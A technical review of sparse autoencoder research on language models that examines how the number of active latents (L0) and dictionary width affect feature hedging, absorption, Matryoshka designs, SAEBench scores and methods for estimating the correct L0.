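No published experiment seems to widen an SAE while holding its L0 fixed at a value known to be too low, and then compare its latents with the true features. A simple test would be to train SAEs with 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 latents on the 50-feature toy model at L0 = 5, and count how many latents match one feature, how many mix features and how many stand for combinations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead narrowed the SAE to 25 latents.

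The closest experiment on a language model is the width series in *Feature Hedging*, where hedging fell as width grew. Its BatchTopK SAEs all had k = 25, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated the correct L0 for the same layer at about 200 to 250. If that estimate is right, L0 was far too low at every width.

However, the hedging degree is better at detecting too few latents than too low an L0, because it only measures features that leave old latents when new ones are added. If two features already have their own latents and mix because one latent often fails to fire, adding latents for other features may not change anything, and h would miss the mixing. This may also explain why L0 seemed unimportant in that paper. When L0 was varied from about 5 to 200, very low values raised the hedging degree of BatchTopK SAEs, but the effect was minor compared with that of width.

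Results on reconstruction error are not decisive either. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained SAEs on a weather-forecasting network and found that width had no measurable effect on error at low k. OpenAI's scaling law also predicts that width helps less at low k, but not that it stops helping. Dead latents may explain the weather result more simply. They revived slowly in the sparsest SAEs, and in some they never fully revived, so the extra width may hardly have been used.

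### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is mainly a problem in wide SAEs. *Feature Hedging* gives the example of a latent that seems to respond to cities in the USA but does not activate on New York or Detroit, which each have their own latent. Those latents also represent "city in the USA", so the reconstruction is still correct.

Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on a fifth of those (5% of all inputs), each with strength 1. An SAE with one correct latent per feature has 0.30 latents active per input on average. If the specific latent instead points along the sum of the two features, the general latent can be inactive whenever the specific one is active, which lowers the average to 0.25. The error is zero in both cases, so a sparsity penalty favours the SAE with absorption.

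For the same pair of features, widening an SAE from one latent to two replaces hedging with absorption. The table compares the two faults.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Squared reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Features affected | Any correlated features | Hierarchical features |
| Effect on the general latent | It takes on part of the specific feature | It fails to fire when the specific feature is present |
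| Where it appears | Encoder and decoder equally | Encoder and decoder differently |
| Effect of more width | Weaker | Stronger |

*A is for Absorption* (2024), which introduced the problem, shows that absorption is the best strategy for an SAE trained to be sparse, and that changing the SAE's width or sparsity was not enough to remove it. In toy models, absorption still appeared when the strength of the features varied, although the general latent fired weakly on some of the inputs that full absorption would make it miss. A weak form also appeared when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one, and when the SAE used TopK instead of an L1 penalty.

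Dorrell shows that this follows from the L1 objective itself. In the idealised L1 problem, a dictionary can't be optimal if one of its latents fires only when another does. Correct latents for a hierarchy fire in this way, since "New York" should fire only when "city in the USA" does. The optimal dictionary must therefore split the hierarchy, whatever the language model does internally. His theorem covers the L1 objective and doesn't directly apply to a fixed k.

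### Are the latents of larger SAEs more basic?

Leask and colleagues tested whether widening an SAE brings it closer to a complete list of basic features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, and the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

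They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Adding a latent should lower the error if the smaller SAE has no similar latent, because it supplies missing information. If a similar latent exists, the error should rise because the SAE then counts the same information twice. The cosine similarity between decoder directions predicted fairly well which of these would happen, and they set the boundary at 0.7 for GPT-2.

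By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed inputs with that phrase noticeably worse than others. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. Two SAEs of the same width shared 94% of their latents under the same rule, so differences between training runs do not explain so many new latents.

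So extra width adds information that smaller SAEs lack, which agrees with the results on hedging. The remaining latents in a larger SAE had close counterparts in the smaller one. Swapping them in almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some of them resembled several smaller-SAE latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E.

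Given a list of one latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Many of the parts also closely resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which suggests that some latents in large SAEs are combinations of units that smaller SAEs learn.

These results do not prove that the smaller units are the real ones. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found leave out much of what the larger latents contain. A sparse decomposition will also split almost anything into parts, and the language model may well have a direction for Einstein as well as directions for science and Germany. Leask and colleagues conclude only that no single width gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and they advise choosing the width by trying several on the task.

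They attribute the combinations to the sparsity penalty. Too low an L0 would also produce combinations, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations because nobody knows the correct L0 for GPT-2 small. With the penalty held constant, L0 rose from 35 to 44 over the first three doublings of width, then stayed about level while the width grew another sixteenfold. If the SAE could represent more and more features over that range, the level L0 is consistent with a growing shortage of active latents. But L0 would also stay level if the new latents mostly represented rare features or replaced old ones.

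### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to get the benefits of width without absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how they train several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. The first $m_1$ latents form the smallest dictionary, the first $m_2$ latents the next, and so on up to the full width. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it, and training minimises the sum of all their errors:

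$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The sizes can be fixed before training or drawn at random for each batch. Some versions add a sparsity penalty for each size and a loss that revives dead latents.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the latent for "city in the USA", not the one for "New York". If the general latent doesn't fire on New York, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither of the two features, each of strength 1, so its error is 2. If the general latent fires, the error is 1. The saving from absorbing "city in the USA" into the "New York" latent now comes with an extra error of 1 in the smallest dictionary.

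According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs tend to be the best or close to it at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept or a spurious correlation, and their performance stays stable or improves as the dictionary grows. However, they may not learn the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, and they reconstructed poorly in the synthetic benchmark described earlier.

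The nesting also brings hedging back, because the smallest dictionary is a very narrow SAE whose latents have to reconstruct activations containing many features that have no latent at that level. In the example, the latent for "city in the USA" can lower the smallest dictionary's error further by mixing in a little of the "New York" feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe this as trading absorption for hedging.

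Their remedy balances the two faults, which push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature, and absorption adds a negative one. They set the balance by multiplying the error of each nested dictionary by a weight $\beta_m$. If only the full dictionary has nonzero weight, the result is an ordinary SAE, which suffers from absorption. If the small dictionaries have large weights, hedging dominates.

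They tested this on a toy model with one general feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three specific ones, each present on 15% of those inputs. A weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary almost cancelled both faults. They started training from the correct latents, so the result shows that a good weight can keep them in place, but not that training would find them from a random start.

The balance also depends on how common the specific features are. When three specific features occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the general feature's inputs, no single weight suited all of them. At the best compromise, about 0.17, the general latent took on some of the most common feature, and the rarest feature's latent absorbed some of the general one. A language model has specific features of every frequency, so any single weight for a dictionary is a compromise. The researchers suggest learning a separate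 weight for each latent but leave that to future work.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE contained four smaller dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller dictionary's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. At a fraction of about 0.75, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32, from largest dictionary to smallest.

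Across ten training runs per setting, this version beat both an ordinary SAE and an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, on a measure of feature splitting, and on a test of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact. Its absorption score was still good. However, heavier weights on the small dictionaries gave better results on a related test, which removes an unwanted association from a classifier. The two tests should measure the same thing, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed.

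The method adds another setting to tune, and the best value for one layer of one model may not carry over to others. It also does not change L0. Every SAE in this comparison had k = 40, about a fifth of the lower estimate for that layer, so despite the gains from balancing, some mixing may have remained that neither the width nor the nesting could remove.

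## Which L0 do tests on language models favour?

No single L0 does best on every test. SAEs with a low L0 usually score best on tests of how easily researchers can describe a latent. An L0 above 400 often works better for changing one fact inside a model without changing the others. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents detect a labelled concept, gives its best results in between, near an L0 of 200 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on two language models. Most released SAEs have an L0 below 100.

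### Early tests on GPT-2 small

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small at many combinations of width and k, and scored them on tests that do not measure reconstruction. More latents generally improved the scores on every test, but the effect of k differed between tests.

One test checks whether an SAE has learned concepts that a language model ought to represent. Gao and colleagues collected 61 data sets, each of which poses a yes-or-no question about a text, for example about its sentiment or its language. For each question they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the lowest loss:

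$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w s_i + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w s_i + b)\big)\big].$$

Here y is the label (1 or 0), $s_i$ is the score of latent i, w and b are the classifier's two fitted numbers, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is low if at least one latent separates the two kinds of text.

Results first improved and then worsened as k grew, and were poor at k = 512, where many latents fire on a large share of tokens. Missed firings cannot explain why SAEs with a very small k did worse, because $s_i$ is the score before TopK, so a latent has a score even when it is not among the top k. The encoder directions of these SAEs must have matched the labelled concepts less well, as the mixing account predicts.

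Luck alone would add little to the gain from width, even though a wider SAE gives the search for the best latent more candidates. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best of 2,048 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.12 with a given concept, and the best of 131,072 about 0.16. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy and point out that it depends on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural.

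Gao and colleagues also tested how well simple token patterns describe a latent, and a small k did best. They used Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that starts from up to 16 texts on which a latent fires. It cuts each text down to the shortest ending that still makes the latent fire at half its original strength or more, then replaces the remaining tokens with padding to see which ones matter. For a latent that fires after "don't stop" and "can't stop", the result should be those two phrases. The looser pattern "stop" would match every case where the latent fires, but also many where it doesn't. They therefore measured both recall, the share of the latent's firings that the patterns predict, and precision, the share of predicted firings that really occur.

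The patterns fitted best for SAEs with many latents and a small k. The SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512 was an exception, but its good fit is misleading. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, so even a pattern that matches every token is right a quarter of the time.

Gao and colleagues then replaced the latents' real activations with the values that the patterns predicted, decoded them, and ran the rest of GPT-2 small on the result. The model's predictions were again better with more latents and a smaller k. The patterns captured more of GPT-2 small than a table of which token tends to follow which, but they cannot describe anything much more complex than a phrase. For one latent in the paper, the pattern had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

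A small k probably helps here because a latent then fires only on tokens where it is among the few strongest, which are its clearest cases. But the patterns describe only when a latent fires, not what its decoder adds to the reconstruction. A latent that fires exactly on golden retrievers but whose decoder also adds a large "dog" component would get a perfect score.

The last test looks at what a latent does to the language model's output. At a given token, Gao and colleagues removed the active latents one at a time and recorded the change in every logit, the model's score for each possible next token, at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. They subtracted the median change at each position and measured how concentrated the remaining changes were:

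$$S = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2.$$

The vector v lists all N changes. If m of them are equal and the rest are zero, the squared ratio is exactly m, so S is the effective fraction of logits that change when the latent is removed. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so N is about 804,000.

Removing a latent gave values of 10–14%, equivalent to 5,000 to 7,000 equally affected tokens at each position, whereas removing one coordinate of the residual stream gave 60%, close to the 64% expected from random changes. Latents had more concentrated effects in SAEs with a larger k, until the trend reversed at k = 512. S does not depend on the overall size of the changes, so the trend is not simply a result of each latent contributing less when more are active.

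### Eight tests on a larger model

The 2024 results on GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. Reconstruction followed similar trends in both models, but tests that rely on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a small model represents concepts such as professions only weakly, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no clear latent for them. The same problem may affect Gao and colleagues' probe scores.

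The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs, trained with seven methods at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Their L0 ranges from 20 to 1,000, while researchers had reported the most interpretable latents at an L0 of 20 to 200. The table shows results for SAEs with 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | A good score means | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model predicts text almost as well from the reconstruction | High |
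| Automated interpretability | A written description of a latent predicts where it fires | Often low |
| Absorption | General latents fire on all the cases they should | High |
| Sparse probing | A single latent detects a labelled concept | Moderate, with small differences |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents frees a classifier from an unwanted association | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing the latents for one concept harms only the classifier for that concept | Above 400 |
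| RAVEL | Swapping latents changes one fact about a thing and leaves its other facts alone | Above 400 |

An eighth test, which removes dangerous biological knowledge from the model, was of limited use because Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge to do well on only one of the available exams.

RAVEL tests whether SAE latents can be used to change one fact in a model without changing others. For example, researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and learn which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris so that the model places Paris in Japan. They then check whether the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. If a latent for the country also encodes some information about the language, copying it changes both. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

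The best scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation came at an L0 above 400, which Karvonen and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, so changing one concept disturbs the others. The same mechanism occurs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, but the benchmark does not test it directly, and absorption could produce similar entanglement.

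Tests that look only at when a latent fires, especially automated interpretability, favour a low L0, while two tests that change the activations through the decoder favour a very high one. A low L0 would produce this pattern if it damaged decoder directions more than the choice of tokens on which latents fire. However, spurious correlation removal also changes the activations, by removing latents, and it works best at a moderate L0. It starts with a classifier that has learned to use, for example, gender when it should recognise professions, and removes the latents most closely tied to gender. It closely resembles targeted probe perturbation, one of the two tests that favour a very high L0, and the difference in their results remains unexplained.

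The probing scores differed little between methods, widths or values of L0. Every SAE scored far higher than 0.65, the score of a baseline that probes single coordinates of the residual stream. SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty did worse than other methods on most tests, but they were the best at detecting a concept with one latent when their L0 was above 200.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for all tasks and recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They decline to combine their tests into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary. The same objection applies to the recommended range, which depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts. Someone who wants latents that are easy to describe and someone who wants to edit a model's beliefs would choose different L0s from the same results.

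### What width changes in these tests

To measure the effect of width, Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores of SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rose with every training method. Absorption became worse with every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries. Most methods also became worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

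Wider SAEs may be worse at removing correlations because they divide a concept such as gender among many specific latents, so removing some of them leaves the rest in place. A less likely cause is that the researchers remove a fixed number of latents, usually 20, which is a much smaller share of 65,000 than of 4,000. Wider SAEs still did worse when the researchers repeated the test with different numbers of latents.

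This finding qualifies Gao and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that all their measures generally improve with size. An SAE scores well on those measures if it has one good latent, if simple patterns describe its latents, and if its latents have concentrated effects. None of them measures whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept, and wider SAEs often do worse at that.

Loss recovered is weak evidence for choosing a width or an L0. The score is 0 for a language model whose activations have been set to zero and 1 for the intact model, and zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores highly. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, they recovered 98.2% of the loss. But by the measure they prefer, the resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's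 computing budget.

The comparison across widths is also weakened because every SAE received the same 500 million training tokens, although wider SAEs need more to converge. By the growth rates Gao and colleagues measured, an SAE with 65,000 latents needs five to six times as many tokens as one with 4,000. The widest SAEs in the benchmark were therefore probably the furthest from convergence, and some of the harm that seems to come from width may come from stopping training early. Karvonen and colleagues did find that most scores had nearly reached their final values after 50 million tokens, but they checked this only for SAEs with 16,000 latents.

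The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs also depends on L0. They did best on most tests of concept detection and separation at an L0 between 40 and 200, but above 200 they were often no better than other methods. Absorption falls as L0 rises, whatever the method, so the nested design may have less absorption to reduce at high L0.

### Detecting mixed latents without labels

Labelled tests cover only the concepts people have labelled, which are a small part of what a language model represents, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain part of the "dog" feature, they will all partly align with any input about dogs, including the latents that should not fire on it.

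The decoder projection score, which they introduced in the 2025 version of *Sparse but Wrong*, measures this in a few steps:

1. Take a batch of B inputs and project each one onto all n decoder directions, which gives B × n numbers.
2. Sort all of these numbers together, from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the number in place N × B, where N is a whole number chosen in advance.

On average, N latents per input then have a projection at least as large as the score. If N is larger than the number of features present on a typical input, the score falls among the projections of latents that should be inactive, so it should be near zero for clean latents and higher for mixed ones.

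In an invented example, three features are at right angles and there are two inputs, one consisting of feature 1 and the other of feature 2, each with strength 1. The table compares clean latents with mixed latents of length 1, where latents 1 and 3 each contain 0.3 of feature 2 and latent 2 contains 0.3 of feature 1.

| Latents | Projections of input 1 | Projections of input 2 | Score at N = 1 | Score at N = 2 |
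|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.95, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.95, 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

At N = 2 the score uses the fourth-largest of the six numbers, and mixing raises it from 0 to 0.3. At N = 1 it uses the second-largest, which belongs to a latent that should fire, and the mixed SAE wrongly looks slightly better. N must therefore exceed the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model, so users have to guess high.

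In the 50-feature toy model, the decoder projection score is lowest when the SAE's L0 equals the true L0, 11. Minimizing the score therefore recovers the true L0 in this model without knowledge of the true features.

In the version published at the ICML conference in 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a simpler measure in its place, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|,$$

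where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent i. This needs no inputs and no choice of N, although an SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs. The absolute value matters because negative mixing counts too. If two latents of length 1 contain the same extra feature with weights of 0.3 and −0.3, their cosine similarity is −0.09, and it adds 0.09 to the sum just as two positive weights would.

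Averaged over five training runs in the 50-feature model, the measure again had its minimum at an L0 of 11. The minimum was also at 11 for JumpReLU SAEs. For the SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum was at about 7.6, the best L0 at that width.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the measure rises when at least two latents mix in the same additional feature, but it would not change if each latent picked up a different feature that no other latent contained. Hedging should seldom produce that pattern, because general features spread into the latents for many specific ones.

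Real decoder directions are also never all at right angles. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained a tenth of one common feature, the average would rise only to about 0.0185. Mixing therefore raises the average only slightly above a background level that depends on the model.

Absorption also raises the measure. If the latents for "New York" and "Detroit" each absorb "city in the USA" at equal strength, their cosine similarity becomes 0.5. Absorption gets worse as L0 falls, so a rise in similarity at low L0 could come from absorption, hedging or both. Either would be a reason to raise L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set out to detect only hedging.

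### An elbow near an L0 of 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They varied L0 and trained three SAEs at each value, using 500 million tokens per SAE. They then compared the similarity measure with sparse probing on more than 100 tasks from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

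Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that in that study, SAEs with a low L0 did worse on downstream tasks, and SAEs in general did worse than supervised methods. The new experiments test whether the low-L0 SAEs did worse because their L0 was too low.

On Llama, as in the toy model, the similarity measure was high at low L0, fell to a clear minimum and rose again. On Gemma it was also high at low L0 and fell sharply, but then it changed little over a wide range of L0, with no obvious best point. In both models the curve has an elbow near an L0 of 200, just above the values where similarity rises sharply, and sparse probing performance peaked there too.

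The toy models suggest why the stretch is shallow. In them, reconstruction error pushes latents to mix only when L0 is below its true value, so damage above that value may build up slowly. An elbow would then mark where that pressure starts.

But the agreement with probing is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the elbow on the grounds that it fits the probing scores. The toy experiments suggested choosing the L0 at which similarity is lowest. On layer 5 of Gemma, similarity is lowest somewhere in the shallow stretch, not at the elbow, so that rule would have picked an L0 with worse probing results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also read the elbow off the plots by eye. They acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding an exact optimum.

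Probing can get worse at low L0 even if the latents are not mixed, so a drop in probing alone doesn't show that they are. Suppose an SAE had perfectly correct latents but could activate only five of them per input, when a typical input has 11 features. Six features would have no active latent, so a classifier that reads active latents would miss them. The rise in decoder similarity at the same L0 links the poor probing results to the decoder directions. Gao and colleagues' probes, which read latent scores before TopK, support the same link on a different model.

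L0 had a small effect on concept detection in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs on a billion tokens each and fitted classifiers to 16 latents at a time. As L0 varied from the tens to about 3,000, almost all F1 scores stayed between about 0.78 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect, so an SAE with the wrong L0 loses a few hundredths on this test. For a researcher who only wants to detect concepts, L0 is worth choosing carefully but is unlikely to determine whether an SAE is useful. The effect on steering or editing a model could be much larger, but these experiments did not measure it.

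Karvonen and colleagues, who include Chanin, also studied layer 12, so the two sets of results are directly comparable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 at that layer at about 200 to 250. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150, though they found that SAEs scored best on two tests at an L0 above 400. The SAEs in their benchmark had twice as many latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the best L0 to rise with width, so width does not explain the lower recommendation. It is probably lower because it also takes into account tests of how easily people can describe latents.

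The language-model experiments also don't show whether the elbow moves with width. The SAEs that *Sparse but Wrong* trained on language models for these comparisons all had 32,768 latents, so the elbow near 200 may not apply to an SAE with a million latents.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

On layer 12, SAEs trained with BatchTopK and JumpReLU both had high decoder similarity and poor probing results at low L0, but they differed at high L0. With BatchTopK, similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 200 and then rose. With JumpReLU, it was lowest nearer 250 to 300 and rose much less beyond that, and probing results stayed much better.

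The only difference after training is that a BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all latents, while a JumpReLU SAE has one for each. In an invented example, one latent scores 10 when its feature is present and 3 from interference when it is absent, while another scores 2 and 0.5. With thresholds of 5 and 1, each latent fires only when its feature is present. A single threshold low enough to catch the second feature also lets the first latent fire on interference. As L0 rises, a shared threshold has to fall, and more latents fire when they should not.

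The trained SAEs partly fit this account. The BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as it must for more latents to fire. The average JumpReLU threshold was much lower but rose with L0, as did the spread of thresholds across latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not expect the average to rise, and suggest that the rise offsets a simultaneous increase in the encoder's bias, the constant each latent adds to its score before the threshold applies.

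They also point to a difference in training. In Anthropic's JumpReLU procedure, which they used, the training signal passes through the thresholds, so the thresholds and encoder can adjust to each other. BatchTopK sets its cut-off by ranking scores, and the cut-off receives no training signal. Their BatchTopK SAEs relied more on the encoder bias, whose values had a wider range, perhaps to make up for this. They did not test either explanation by changing one factor at a time.

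For someone unsure which L0 to choose, overestimating it does less harm with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK, while underestimating it harms both about equally. However, reaching an L0 of 250 with JumpReLU takes some trial and error with the sparsity penalty.

### The L0 of released SAEs

Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can browse the latents of published SAEs, and SAELens is a software library for training and loading them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected every SAE that appears in both and has a recorded L0. Most had an L0 below 100, less than half of their estimate of the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the abstract of the ICML version, they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

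The evidence supports this claim reasonably well for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with tens of thousands of latents. For the other SAEs in the collection, it is an extrapolation. The sweeps covered three layers of Gemma 2 2B (5, 12 and 20) and one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, because sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute. The collection pools SAEs for different models, layers and widths, each of which may have its own best L0. By the paper's own reasoning, a narrow SAE needs a lower L0 than a wide one, so an L0 of 60 might be right for some SAEs in the collection.

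Evaluation habits may help keep L0 low. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing new training methods at L0 values from 20 to 200. A researcher who follows that advice on Gemma 2 2B would stop at about the elbow and test only SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too sparse. The benchmark's own SAEs are an exception among released suites. They go up to an L0 of 1,000, so researchers can study higher values without training new SAEs.

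### Finding the elbow means training a whole sweep

Neither measure of mixing gives the right L0 from a single SAE. A decoder similarity of 0.015 is hard to interpret without knowing how it changes with L0, so a researcher has to train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the elbow. Three training runs at each of ten values, with 500 million tokens per run, take 15 billion tokens for one layer. Three runs are not always necessary, and all the SAEs can share the language model's activations, but the search still takes many times as much compute as training one SAE.

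Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the similarity measure alongside probing where labelled tasks exist. They think it is most useful where there are none, as with SAEs trained on models of biology or chemistry. There, it may be the only practical way to tell that L0 is too low.

They also tried to find the right L0 during a single training run. Their procedure starts with L0 too high, because an SAE that becomes too sparse may never recover. Every 100 steps it changes L0 slightly and estimates the slope of decoder similarity with respect to L0. A standard optimiser then moves L0 in the direction that lowers similarity.

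On the shallow stretch above the elbow, the slope is so close to zero that random variation during training can hide it. They therefore add a small bias meant to keep lowering L0 until similarity starts to rise. The printed formula subtracts this bias from the slope, which would raise L0 under ordinary gradient descent, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The procedure worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the starting L0, the size of each change and the strength of the bias all affected the outcome. Decoder similarity also takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, so the search can easily overshoot the elbow and leave the SAE with the mixed latents that the search was meant to prevent.

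## Is there one correct L0?

There is probably no single correct L0 for every SAE trained on a language model. The evidence better supports a range of suitable L0 values for a given layer, width and kind of text. An SAE seems to need an L0 within this range to learn latents close to the model's features, and an L0 below the range does more damage than one above it. Whether one value in the range can be called correct depends on what the model's features are like.

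### The case for a correct L0

Suppose that every feature is a fixed direction, that an activation is the sum of the features present, and that feature i is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. The average number of features per token is then

$$L_0^{*} = \sum_i p_i.$$

The number this formula gives depends only on the language model and the text it processes, not on the SAE. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature toy model, the number is 11, and their SAEs learned the features exactly at that L0.

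Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, but there are indirect signs of it, such as the elbow near an L0 of 200 where probing results peak. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect many indicators to point to similar values near the correct L0, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, two of their indicators roughly agree. For BatchTopK SAEs, the decoder projection score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every N they tried, and the similarity between decoder directions was lowest at a slightly smaller L0. The similarity measure matched the results of probes that read one latent, and the projection score matched those of probes that read 16. They don't know whether this difference means anything.

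The L0 of a JumpReLU SAE is an outcome of training, and in the toy model it stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties. How far this holds elsewhere depends on how feature strengths are distributed, because a latent should fire only if its squared strength exceeds the penalty. If features have an average strength of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers L0 only from 11 to 10.7. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the same change lowers L0 from 9.3 to 7.1.

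So L0 settles at the true value only when features are clearly present or clearly absent. L0 did not plateau in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2 small, where cutting the penalty to a fifth raised it from about 16 to about 64. Those values may lie below the correct L0, so they don't rule out a plateau at a higher L0. A plateau in a language model would be much better evidence that a correct L0 exists than one in a toy model.

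### Is the right L0 enough to recover the features?

Other synthetic experiments show that an SAE can have the right L0 and still miss the features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from features with random directions, with an average of 60 features active per input. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 60 and measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its matched latent.

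| Number of features | Recovery with k = 60 |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

The last figure is little better than chance, since the closest of 12,288 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.14. This difficulty does not arise in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's basic toy models because they have no superposition. In Choi and colleagues' data, up to 16 features share each dimension.

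The activations did contain enough information to find the features. Choi and colleagues also tested their own method, ConSDL, which has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the few latents and strengths that best rebuild the activation, then updates the decoder. Its recovery was 0.98 even with 12,288 features. The TopK SAEs therefore failed because of how they were trained or because of their encoder, which has to pick the active latents in a single step.

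ConSDL also did well with an L0 that was too high. When some features were much more common than others, it used about 90 active latents per input and still reached a recovery of 0.97. With the most uneven frequencies, it used 117 and reached 0.92. If the data still averaged 60 active features per input, these L0s were one and a half to two times the true value, which counts against the idea that only one L0 works.

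One argument for a correct L0 is that TopK SAEs are far more sensitive to L0 than other methods. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a variable-sparsity test on synthetic data with 128 features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. The right L0 may therefore be necessary for the SAEs that researchers actually train, even if it isn't sufficient and other methods don't need it.

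### One setting for all latents and tokens

L0 is an average, and the best firing rate may differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000, and plotted how strongly activations project onto the decoder directions. Most latents are unrelated to a given token, so if the latents are clean, the projections should form a narrow peak around zero.

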